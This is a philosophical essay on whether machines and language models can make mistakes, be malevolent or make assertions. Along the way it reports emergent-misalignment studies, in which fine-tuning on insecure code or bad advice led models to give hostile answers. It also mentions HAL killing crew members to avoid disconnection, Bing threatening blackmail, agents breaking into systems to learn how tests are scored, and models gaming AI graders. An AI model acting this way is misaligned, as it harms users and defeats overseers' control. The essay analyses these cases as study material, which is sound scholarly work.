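A language model that works through a problem in writing may have no separate checker, but it may still write "wait, that's not right" after a wrong step and change it. Unlike the proof system, it isn't limited to kinds of error that somebody listed in advance. But it learned from text in which people correct themselves, so it may write "wait" only because people do. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues had models review their own answers to maths problems without outside help. The models tended to do slightly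 worse afterwards, partly because they changed right answers to wrong ones. This suggests that they were imitating the form of a review but weren't very good at finding mistakes.

Training has since improved this. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model that it had rewarded mainly for correct final answers, without first training it on worked examples. During training, the model began to write longer solutions and go back over its earlier steps.

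*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that asked for the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek's V3 model answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The company's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out, considered each letter in turn and reliably gave the right answer, 1. Models receive text in chunks that often contain several letters, and spelling the word out makes the letters available one by one. The written steps therefore seem to have helped R1 answer correctly.

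An experimenter could test whether a model's corrections respond to actual mistakes by changing a digit in its working and letting it continue. If the model is trying to get the sum right, it should often find the altered digit, and it should write "wait" much less often when nothing has been altered. Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" offers some evidence that models can do this, because Claude's judgement about the planted word depended on its own earlier activations. Claude therefore seems to have checked what it had apparently written against its own earlier state, not against a standard supplied from outside.

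### When guessing pays

How a machine should avoid mistakes also depends on how people score it. Kalai and colleagues asked a language model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Kalai and colleagues argue that such plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations, persist partly because most tests reward guessing.

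Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, giving it scores p points on average, while declining scores 0. Guessing is therefore the better strategy whenever there is any chance of being right. Someone who guesses the birthdays of 365 strangers will score about one point more, on average, than someone who admits to not knowing them. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

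They propose to state a confidence level, t, in the instructions and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. So answering is better than declining if p is greater than t, and worse if p is less than t.

A wrong answer loses 1 point if t is 0.5, 3 points if t is 0.75 (the paper gives 2, but this doesn't fit its own formula), and 9 points if t is 0.9. If a model has 80% confidence in the date of a battle, its expected score for answering is 0.6 points when a mistake loses 1 point, 0.2 when it loses 3, and −1 when it loses 9. It should give the date in the first two cases and answer "I don't know" in the last.

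The same problem arises when engineers use right-or-wrong scores to train a model. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that such rewards don't penalise guessing and often make a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. They had models state a confidence, q, with each answer, and added a Brier score to the reward. This score penalises the squared difference between q and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). If the model's real chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its real chance of being right. Training with this reward improved both accuracy and the match between confidence and accuracy.

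### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, measures what the firm calls a hallucination rate. This is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals to answer. A rate of 50% means that when a model fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one half the time, not that half of all its answers are false.

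Rates differed widely in the autumn of 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

A more accurate model doesn't necessarily guess less. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and Argon only 48%, yet Carbon had the higher hallucination rate. The rate can also fall sharply while accuracy rises only modestly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that this happened on an earlier version of the test, where the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model differed mainly in how it responded when it didn't have the right answer.

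The best model depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The firm's own net score deducts as much for a wrong answer as it gives for a right one, and the last column below shows the approximate scores with a 9-point penalty instead. All figures are per 100 questions. Those for wrong answers and the 9-point penalty are calculated from the firm's rounded results.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score if a mistake costs 1 | Score if a mistake costs 9 |
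|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | about 12 | 67 | about −30 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | about 4 | 54 | about 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | about 2 | 46 | about 30 |

The heavier penalty reverses the order. This is a little unfair to Claude Fable 5.2, which might have declined more questions if someone had told it that it would lose 9 points for each mistake. Artificial Analysis uses a different weighting in its overall ranking of models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the total and a low hallucination rate for 5%.

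### Whose rule the model has learned

Millikan's account has an awkward consequence if training kept whatever produced more right answers and guessing produced more of them. Inventing a plausible birthday is then part of what the model's states are for. The date is false, so the model has made an error of conclusion, but it has done what its training selected it to do. By that standard it had no reason to say "I don't know", although the user who wrote "if you know" was applying a different one.

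Mowshowitz (2026) makes a broader complaint of this kind in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. This is one commentator's impression, but we should expect such behavior if the graders' ratings don't match what users want and only those ratings affect the training.

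A model that guesses may still be trying to do well by some standard. If an exam doesn't penalise wrong answers, it is sensible for a student to fill in every blank, but if we saw only her answers, we might wrongly conclude that she didn't mind making mistakes. A high hallucination rate is therefore poor evidence that a model isn't trying to conform to any rule. Nor does a low rate give us good reason to think it is trying, since training might have made it decline to answer more often.

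Varying the stated penalty would be more informative. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers when its confidence is above the stated level and otherwise declines, whatever that level is. They leave open whether existing models do this, though Fenoglio reports that models have some ability to estimate what they know. An experimenter could ask a model the same thousand questions with t set to 0.5, 0.75 and an unusual value such as 0.83. A model with a fixed habit of guessing would answer much the same questions each time. If the model declined more of the questions it was less sure about as t rose, it would be adjusting its behaviour to a rule it had just been given.

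On a functional account, that would be good evidence that the model intends to conform to a normative rule. Baker could still object that the model can't think "I shall follow this rule", but this is her general argument about the first-person perspective and isn't specific to mistakes.

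## Malevolence

Baker wrote that machines can't be malevolent because, "having no intentions at all, they can hardly have wicked intentions". If her general argument that machines have no intentions fails, this remark does very little to show whether they can be malevolent, since a machine might intend to deliver blood samples without ever intending anyone harm. We would then need to know which intentions make something malevolent, and whether malevolence depends on intention at all.

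### Four men at the pump

Four men might work Anscombe's pump and send poisoned water to the house. An enemy of the family pumps because he wants them to suffer. An heir has nothing against them but pumps because he will get the house when they die. A labourer, Anscombe's indifferent man, knows about the poison but is just doing his job. A plumber hasn't noticed the poison.

The family dies in every case, but only the enemy wants the harm for its own sake. The heir intends it as a means, and if the family emigrated and gave him the house, he would happily stop pumping. The labourer and the plumber don't intend the deaths. We would readily call the enemy malevolent, and probably the heir too. The labourer is better described as callous, and the plumber as careless at worst.

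The heir suits Baker's argument best, because he intends harm by definition. The enemy is a harder case, because "malevolent" comes from the Latin for "wishing ill", and a man can wish his neighbour ill for thirty years without ever intending to do anything about it. A being with desires but no intentions could therefore be malevolent, so Baker's inference from a lack of intentions to a lack of malevolence fails for ill will that never leads to action. The inference still holds for the kind of malevolence that people fear in machines, which involves acting to cause harm. Someone who pumps poison to make a family suffer intends that suffering as well as wishing for it.

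### Did HAL commit murder?

In 1981, a malfunctioning robot arm in a Japanese factory pushed a repairman into a machine that crushed him. The repairman hadn't followed the instructions for shutting the arm down. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, first published in the 1990s, Dennett (2020) suggests that an American newspaper reported the accident because people imagine that a robot might have evil intentions.

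Murder requires *mens rea*, a guilty mind. Dennett takes this to mean a purpose, a belief or negligence. It doesn't require feelings, and a murderer who is calm is no less guilty. Dennett thinks many computer programs already have simple purposes and beliefs. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that won a game against the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996. While Kasparov was attacking its king, Deep Blue calculated that it had time to capture a stray pawn, a move its designers would never have dared to try.

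Deep Blue still couldn't be guilty of anything, partly because no move in chess is a crime. Dennett adds that moral responsibility requires beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires. Deep Blue never searches the same line of play twice, but only because its designers built it that way. It can't notice a bad habit in its own thinking and decide to drop it, so there would be no point in criticising it. A being that can think about beliefs and desires can also deceive others and itself. Dennett would also require some understanding of human life, but not much, since we blame many people who are bad at imagining what others feel.

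Ill will doesn't obviously require these conditions for blame. A machine that wanted people to suffer and could plan how to make them suffer would be dangerous even if it never reflected on what it wanted.

HAL is the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. After two astronauts discuss disconnecting it, HAL kills one of them and three hibernating members of the crew. Dennett supposes that HAL is conscious and can think about its own thoughts, and then looks for excuses:

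- Insanity. If HAL has states that work like emotions, the strain of the mission may have unbalanced them, which would diminish its responsibility.
- Brainwashing. HAL's training may have left it unable to respond to reasons. The only sign of this is that HAL made a mistake, and Dennett doesn't think much of that evidence, because any intelligent machine can make mistakes.
- Duress. HAL may have killed in self-defence. Dennett argues that disconnecting HAL was assault, not murder, because someone could later reconnect its memory. But HAL may not have known this.

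HAL may also have believed that the mission would fail without it. If so, Dennett thinks it faced the same dilemma a person would. Arthur C. Clarke's novel describes HAL as acting without rancour or pity. If that is right, HAL resembles the heir, for whom the deaths are a means to an end, and it could be guilty of murder without bearing the crew any ill will.

### Hostile answers from insecure code

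In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a narrow kind of training could make a language model sound malevolent. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on 6,000 examples that each paired a request for computer code with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't warn about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the researchers then asked questions unrelated to programming, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because the model behaves badly in ways that its training examples didn't contain.

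It did so only some of the time. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting answers. The better guide is the 6% rate on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained two control models, one on secure code and the other on the same insecure code, but with the user requesting it for a good reason, such as teaching a class. Neither became broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching examples were harmless because one could explain the flawed code without assuming malicious intentions. Dubiński and colleagues later found, however, that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching examples gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question resembled those examples. GPT-4o hardly ever did.

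In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law and other subjects instead of bad code. Training on good advice had no such effect. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

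To look for the cause, Wang and colleagues used a second network to break GPT-4o's activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. One feature that became more active after the bad training responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with downloadable weights. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for text that activated such features and found stories about villains and domination.

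The effect is real but less general than early reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both very large, and could often avoid it by ending training a little earlier. The rates also depend on how the answers are judged. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, scored the same answers in several reasonable ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small model only on unpopular tastes in art and design, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned.

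Wang and colleagues' definition of misalignment includes "malicious intent to harm or control humans", but they use another language model to judge this from the answer alone. Its ratings can show that a text sounds malicious, as Iago's speeches do, but not whether anything that produced the text intends harm.

### Ill will or a villain's part

The training may have given these models a lasting disposition to harm people, or it may have led them to play villains, a role they had learned from fiction and the internet. Either would explain the hostile answers.

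The internal features support the view that the models are playing a villain, since the same features respond to villains in text. Wang and colleagues also found references to a "bad boy persona" in some of the models' written reasoning steps, which supports the same view. The hostility can also depend on trivial cues. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when told that the user was bored on a road trip. A disposition can have a trigger, as some people are violent only when drunk, but it would be strange for hatred to depend on a mention of fishing.

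The hostility is also easy to remove. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated it with about 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that these quick cures can depend on the length of the answers in the training examples. When the lengths were matched, further training could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. The cure is less impressive in light of this, but the hostility still doesn't look settled.

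The best evidence for something deeper than role-playing comes from Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They trained models to play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted things we now know to be false. They then told the model it had made such a claim, said that many experts disagreed, and asked whether it was sure. The role-playing models stood by the claim only 14% of the time. A model with emergent misalignment stood by false claims 56% of the time, and its internal activity had shifted towards treating some of them as true, especially claims that denied or excused historical atrocities.

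So emergent misalignment isn't just shallow role-play. But a more thorough method of training a character produced models that stood by their character's false beliefs 62% of the time, with a smaller internal shift. This suggests that a model can hold on to a part quite firmly. The internal measure may also track how plausible a statement sounds rather than what the model believes. Sincerely believing that a massacre was justified is different from wanting to hurt anyone now.

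Some results fit neither reading well. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, asked models which description fitted them, that of a well-behaved AI system or that of a misaligned one. Models trained on bad medical or financial advice nearly always chose the misaligned system. A model trained on insecure code always chose the well-behaved one, although it had given a harmful answer to 65% of the test questions at least once in ten attempts. If this model was playing a villain, it is odd that it did not describe itself as one, since an actor normally knows his role. A malevolent agent might lie about itself, but it would then probably make more effort to hide its harmful answers.

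Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, suggest that the training also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had GPT-4o answer a moral questionnaire as each of a hundred people. It chose the ends of the scale 19% of the time before the training and 73% afterwards. Training on secure code raised the figure to 48%, so insecure code explains only part of the change. One explanation may not fit every model, since Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways.

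Nearly all this evidence consists of answers to questions, and actions would be better evidence. An experimenter could put one of these models in charge of a simulated hospital's appointments, where it could do harm too dull for a story, such as moving a patient's scan to a week when he is abroad. A model that bore people ill will should do such harm, and try something else if a clerk moved the scan back. A model playing a villain would have less reason to do this, and it should stop if the experimenter ended the scene. To distinguish ill will from harm done as a means to an end, the experimenter could use Ward's test, which is to guarantee the benefits of the harm whether or not the model does it, and see whether the model stops.

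On present evidence, I think playing the part of a villain explains more of the results than a lasting disposition does. That isn't very reassuring, because a model that plays a villain with real tools may intend the harm it does, just as the man who plays a burglar in a real house may.

### The law of risky agents

Most of the harm that machines do requires neither real nor acted malevolence. The robot arm in Japan had a fault. A hospital robot that blocks a fire exit because its training gave no weight to keeping exits clear is more like the labourer. Agents that break into a company's computers to learn how a test is scored need not bear the company any ill will.

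This is a problem for the law, because liability often depends on what someone intended. If an AI program has no intentions, a firm might escape liability by using a program instead of a person. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes to prevent this with two methods that courts already use. Courts can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or they can apply an objective standard, judging whether someone took reasonable care regardless of what they intended.

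In both cases the people and companies behind the program are responsible. They may be liable for what it does on their behalf, for training or supervising it carelessly, or for offering it to the public when they should have known it was dangerous. Ayres and Balkin accept that the law has good reasons to consider people's mental states. If people could be liable for any false statement about a politician, they might be afraid to speak, but a program has no freedom of speech to protect and nothing to fear.

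Suppose someone asks a chatbot to list a senator's crimes, and it invents several. In American law, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask this about a chatbot. They would ask whether the company designed the chatbot with reasonable care, as one would with a faulty product. If the user wrote the prompt to get damaging material, true or not, and then published it, the user is the one who acted with malice.

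Ayres and Balkin assert without argument that present programs lack human-like intentions, but most of their proposal doesn't depend on this claim. Employers are liable for much of what their employees do at work, even though employees have intentions. Finding the person responsible is a more practical difficulty. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's observation that corporations, and even rivers and Hindu idols with legal personality, have always acted through human officeholders whom a court can question and replace. An AI agent sometimes has no identifiable human behind it.

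### Why a machine's aims still matter

Someone who has to prevent the next accident needs to know what the machine was trying to do, though a court deciding who pays for the damage may not. A fence around the robot arm would probably have saved the repairman in 1981, but it would only delay a robot that was trying to reach him. If a system does harm as a means, its engineers can look for what the harm achieves and remove the incentive, but if it is merely indifferent, they have to make it take account of something it has been ignoring.

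A system's aims also affect what counts as reasonable care. A company that knows its system looks for ways round safeguards should test it more thoroughly than one whose system stops when something blocks it. So even an objective standard for the company may require someone to investigate the system's aims.

Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts should sometimes treat an AI system's actions as intentional. They propose factors for deciding when to do so for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. They draw on experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies. A court could reasonably ask, for example, whether the system tried another way of causing the harm after a safeguard stopped one attempt.

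## Assertions and questions

Baker also denied that computers can make assertions or ask questions. Computers can print "The ward is at 40 degrees" or "Where is the file?", so on her view asserting and asking must require more than producing the right sentence.

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished uttering a meaningful sentence from what a speaker does in uttering it. If Nina says "The paint is wet", she may be warning her landlord or making an excuse for not having finished. *What Might Machines Mean?* (Green and Michel, 2022) describes speech acts as acts one can perform by saying, and meaning, that one is performing them. Asserting and promising qualify, but convincing doesn't, because nobody convinces a listener just by saying "I convince you". The speaker must also mean it, so someone who mutters "I promise to visit you" in her sleep makes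 no promise, and an actor playing Hamlet doesn't assert that he knew Yorick.

### Telling someone openly

Paul Grice and P. F. Strawson explained the difference by the speaker's intentions. On their view, Nina asserts to her landlord that the paint is wet if she utters a suitable sentence and

1. intends him to believe that the paint is wet,
2. intends him to recognise that she intends this, and
3. intends him to believe it partly because he recognises this.

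Grice used two examples to show why the first intention isn't enough. A murderer who leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene wants the police to believe that man did it, but he hasn't told them so, because his plan works only if they don't notice his intention. Herod openly shows Salome the head of John the Baptist, but he hasn't told her that John is dead, because she can see that for herself.

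If this account of assertion is right, Baker's conclusion follows from her general claim, because a machine with no intentions does not meet the first condition. It cannot ask questions either, since someone who asks a question intends her listener to tell her something because he recognises that she wants to know it.

The account may be too strict even for people, however. Carson's student seems to assert that he didn't cheat, though he doesn't intend the dean to believe him. Green and Michel describe a tax official who writes to a taxpayer that she still owes $198. The official is authorised to write this and is plainly telling her something, but he probably doesn't also have to intend her to believe it by recognising that he wants her to. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, add that children under three may be unable to think about other minds in this way, and that adults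 often talk without doing so. A Gricean can reply that such intentions are usually implicit, but then a machine would need only implicit ones too.

### Prayers for rain

Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, leaves open whether language models have intentions. He argues that they can't have intentions about what anyone believes or wants, which are the kind that Grice's conditions require. His argument has four steps:

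1. Nothing can learn what causes what from statistical data alone, unless it starts with some causal assumptions.
2. Language models start with no such assumptions and learn from statistical data alone, so they don't understand causation.
3. A theory of mind, the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing mental states, is a theory about what those states cause. So language models have no theory of mind.
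4. Speech acts require intentions about other people's mental states, and so a theory of mind. So language models can't perform them.

The first step comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates it with church records from Murcia in Spain, which cover the years 1600 to 1836. Rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The economists who studied the records think that drought explains this, because a long dry spell in Murcia tends to end in rain and also makes people pray. In Pearl's notation, the first of these statements is then true and the second false:

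P(rain | prayer) > P(rain)

P(rain | do(prayer)) > P(rain)

The "do" means that somebody intervenes to bring about the prayer, whatever the weather has been like. The records establish the first statement but can't settle the second, because they would look the same if prayer did bring rain.

Tiehen then imagines that a church in Murcia uses a chatbot to answer prayer requests online. He thinks the chatbot wouldn't be praying even if it wrote "Please God, make it rain" at all the right moments, because it would have no idea that anyone might understand the words and act on them.

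Pearl is right about records like these, but a language model's training text isn't much like them. It includes reports of experiments and explanations of what causes what, among them the economists' explanation of the rain. Tiehen could say that a model learns these only as patterns of words, but that is harder to say of agents that learn by acting. A coding agent changes a line of a program, runs the tests and sees whether the bug is gone, and engineers train models on the results of such attempts. Because the agent has intervened, its data can show what its changes cause.

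Tiehen points out that the ability to act on the world doesn't guarantee causal understanding, and that Pearl thinks most animals lack it. But step 2 was supposed to show that models couldn't acquire causal understanding, because the answer wasn't in their data. For agents that learn from their own interventions, we have to find out by experiment whether they acquire it. Tiehen also accepts that engineers could build causal assumptions into a machine, so his argument doesn't support Baker's claim about all computers, even if he is right about language models.

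Test results seem to count against step 3. In 2023, a team at Microsoft told GPT-4 that Alice had put a photo in one shared folder and that Bob had moved it to another without telling her. GPT-4 said Alice would look in the first folder, which requires distinguishing what she believes from what is true. In a 2024 study, it correctly answered 93% of questions about thoughts nested six deep ("I know that you believe that I want..."), compared with 82% for human adults. Tomer Ullman had found that small changes to stories like Alice's led the older GPT-3.5 to answer incorrectly, so it may have memorised the standard versions. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

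Tiehen has two answers to these results. First, he argues that people have to infer that someone is in pain, whereas a model can read the word "pain" in its training text and learn which other words go with it. So it could pass the tests without any theory about what pain causes. Second, he argues that a system with a theory of mind would constantly use it to plead, bargain and lie in pursuit of its goals, and he sees little sign of this. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar in February 2023 that it could blackmail him, it did nothing to follow up the threat.

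The first answer could explain away any correct statement about minds, so the argument depends mostly on the second. Unlike the first, the second can be overturned by new evidence. When GPT-4 dropped hints to get a user to say "banana", it was at least trying to influence a person with words.

A better test would involve what the listener believes. Suppose the hospital robot needs a porter to move the bed out of corridor B, but he wrongly thinks the robot has already gone through. If the robot keeps track of his beliefs, it should tell him that it is still waiting, unless he is looking straight at it.

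### A bat in the window

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) makes the more radical claim that a chatbot's sentences have no meaning, in which case it can't assert anything with them.

In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally take her to be talking about one. But what she said still seems to be false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that her intention helps determine what "bat" means here, even when another interpretation would be more sensible.

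Their other example is "There is something in the boot." In Canada a boot is something to wear, while in Britain it may also be the trunk of a car, so Sita's intention must settle which kind of English she is speaking. But she can't use the word to mean a car's trunk among Canadians unless she has reason to expect them to understand. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the point applies to every word, because any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and something has to connect it to one of them.

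The intention can be implicit. Sita only needs a concept of the animal that explains why she says "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models have even this. A model receives text as numbered chunks, and "bat" gets the same number whichever kind of bat is meant. They infer that nothing inside the model could determine which kind its own "bat" refers to.

This is true of the model's input but not of its later processing. Each layer of the network adjusts its representation of a word based on the words around it, so "bat" ends up with different activations after "cave" and after "cricket". An experimenter could let a model begin a story with "A bat was stuck in the window", replace the activations for the animal with those for the sport, and see whether the story goes on to mention wings or a handle. If the story changed accordingly, the model would have a state that explains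 its use of "bat" much as Sita's concept explains hers. Anthropic's researchers did a similar experiment with the rhymes in Claude's couplets.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also compare how Sita and a model would answer a question about getting from Jackson Heights to New York University. Sita remembers which train goes there. The model calculates which chunks of text are likely to come next, picks one partly at random, and repeats. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, the blogger anotherpanacea objects to this style of argument, arguing that a similar description of neurons would include no single step that contained an intention, even though people have intentions.

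### Words with a history

Another reply is that words get their meaning from the community that uses them. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine that Luke reads a single sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that he proved arithmetic incomplete, and texts it to a friend. Gödel proved this, so Luke has said something false about Peano, even though the only thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would have said nothing about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen attribute the difference to the word's history. Luke got "Peano" from people whose use of it goes back to Peano, and a language model's training text has the same history.

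But Saul Kripke, who helped to develop this view of names, thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it as others do. A man who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor when he calls the aardvark. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a speaker may need some such "lightweight" intention, and they leave open whether language models have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that the history of the word "bat" can't determine which of the two kinds of bat is meant, because both uses of the word have a history.

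Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that a chatbot's answers have no meaning of their own and that readers supply it. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot answers that a bat can, she takes "bat" to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant and useful. They call the meaning she supplies "ersatz meaning", and it lets her learn something from the answer.

Mandelkern and Linzen have the better explanation of names like "Peano", but it doesn't refute Baker. A photocopy of Luke's message is also about Peano, even though the photocopier hasn't asserted anything. Tiehen grants that a model's sentences have their ordinary English meaning but denies that the model uses them to make assertions.

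### Being answerable for what one says

Some philosophers distinguish a speaker from a photocopier without appealing to the speaker's intentions. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) summarize their argument in terms of two other requirements, though Tiehen describes them as arguing that AI systems can't form intentions. An asserter's outputs must have a descriptive function, which means roughly that their job is to describe how things are. Those who deal with the asserter must also be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms. A model trained only to continue text fails the first requirement. Further training for correct answers may allow it to meet that requirement, but Butlin and Viebahn think it still fails the second.

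Williams and Bayne report that this second requirement has three parts. Listeners must keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Chatbots meet the first condition and perhaps the second, since people's ratings shape them during training. Butlin and Viebahn defend the third with the example of a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings, and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer responds to a loss of credibility, but it would be silly to say that the complaints had punished it.

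A speaker can make an assertion without putting their interests at risk. A dying man with no further use for his reputation can still tell a nurse where he hid his will. So the third condition presumably requires only that the speaker be the kind of being that others can sanction. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that to be that kind of being, a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about some properties of itself or its surroundings.

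Suppose the hospital robot keeps reporting blocked corridors that turn out to be clear. The porters stop believing it, so when a bed really is in the way, nobody comes to move it and the samples arrive late. Losing credibility has frustrated the robot's aims. Whether that is bad *for the robot* depends on whether having an aim and pursuing it flexibly is enough to count as caring about something. By contrast, a chatbot that forgets each conversation usually has no continuing aim that becomes harder to achieve when a user stops trusting it.

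### Speaking for the police

Green and Michel are more optimistic, partly because they replace intentions with objectives. They take this idea from the philosopher David Armstrong, who noted that one can have an objective with little confidence of achieving it. They also suspect that some intentions require consciousness, whereas objectives need not. For a machine to have the objective that a marble be in a bowl, it must represent that state of affairs and treat it as something to bring about. It must also be able to tell marbles from dice, and to infer that a marble in the bowl isn't in the cup.

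Green and Michel compare two imaginary machines. Traffic I is connected to speed cameras and sends out letters, such as one telling a driver that he was doing 100 km/h where the limit is 80 and must pay 50 euros. Green and Michel doubt that Traffic I asserts this, because it has no objectives. RobotCop patrols the roadside, stops speeding drivers and asks them about the circumstances. Depending on their answers, it issues a warning or a fine of up to 20 euros. Green and Michel argue that RobotCop does perform speech acts, because it has beliefs and objectives, the police have authorised it to speak for them, and it says only things to which the police are already committed. They argue that, like the tax official, it doesn't need Gricean intentions as well. They present RobotCop as a machine that engineers could build.

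RobotCop's statements are proxy speech, because they count as speech acts of the police. Baker can therefore reply that the intentions behind them are those of the police officers who set up the system. The example counts against her only if RobotCop does some of the asserting itself. As further evidence, Green and Michel say that RobotCop could lie to drivers who dispute their speed. But in their example its designers programme it to do this a quarter of the time, which makes the lie look like the designers' own. Its discretion over fines is better evidence, because no officer decided that this driver's excuse was good.

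In 2013, Philip Nickel proposed that machines speak as proxies for people or companies. He compared them to an eight-year-old girl who asks for flour at a shop because her father sent her, so that the request is her father's. Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot often has nobody in the father's position. If a student asks a chatbot about the Peloponnesian War, neither the student nor the company that made the chatbot has chosen or endorsed the answer.

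They also use Butlin and Viebahn's dilemma about treating chatbots as proxies. Some proxies only read out a script, but chatbots do more than that. A proxy with more freedom, such as a press secretary, has to understand what she is saying, and her employer can blame her if she gets his views wrong. A chatbot that was a proxy of this second kind would therefore need the abilities that sceptics say it lacks.

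The first objection is convincing for general-purpose chatbots but not for those that answer on a firm's behalf. If a camping shop's chatbot answers a customer's question with "This tent is waterproof", the shop has told her so, and she can complain to the shop if the tent leaks. This does not settle whether the chatbot itself asserted anything.

### Pretending and toddling

Another way to deny that chatbots assert anything, without accusing their users of a mistake, is to say that the users are playing a game. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, illustrates this with ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by repeating people's words and asking stock questions. The secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, had watched him write it but still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Weizenbaum thought such users were deluded, but Mallory thinks the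 secretary could have been imagining a listener without believing there was one.

He holds that the outputs of the chatbots that existed when he wrote are literally meaningless but have meaning within a game of make-believe. People can still learn from them, because make-believe can convey facts. For example, someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where it is, although Italy isn't a boot.

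Williams and Bayne complain that this leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator. Unlike an inaccurate map of Italy, a chatbot can defend what it has said, give reasons for it and withdraw it when someone shows that it is wrong. Mallory can say that these replies are just more moves in the game, but they still make the chatbot more like a speaker than the map is.

Williams and Bayne prefer to call chatbots "proto-asserters". When a toddler is asked what she did today and says "Zoo!", it isn't clear that she has asserted anything, because she has only a partial grasp of words, other minds and the norms of conversation. They compare her to a child who has taken a few unsteady steps and is on the way to walking. Chatbots also have some of the abilities that assertion involves, though not the same ones as toddlers.

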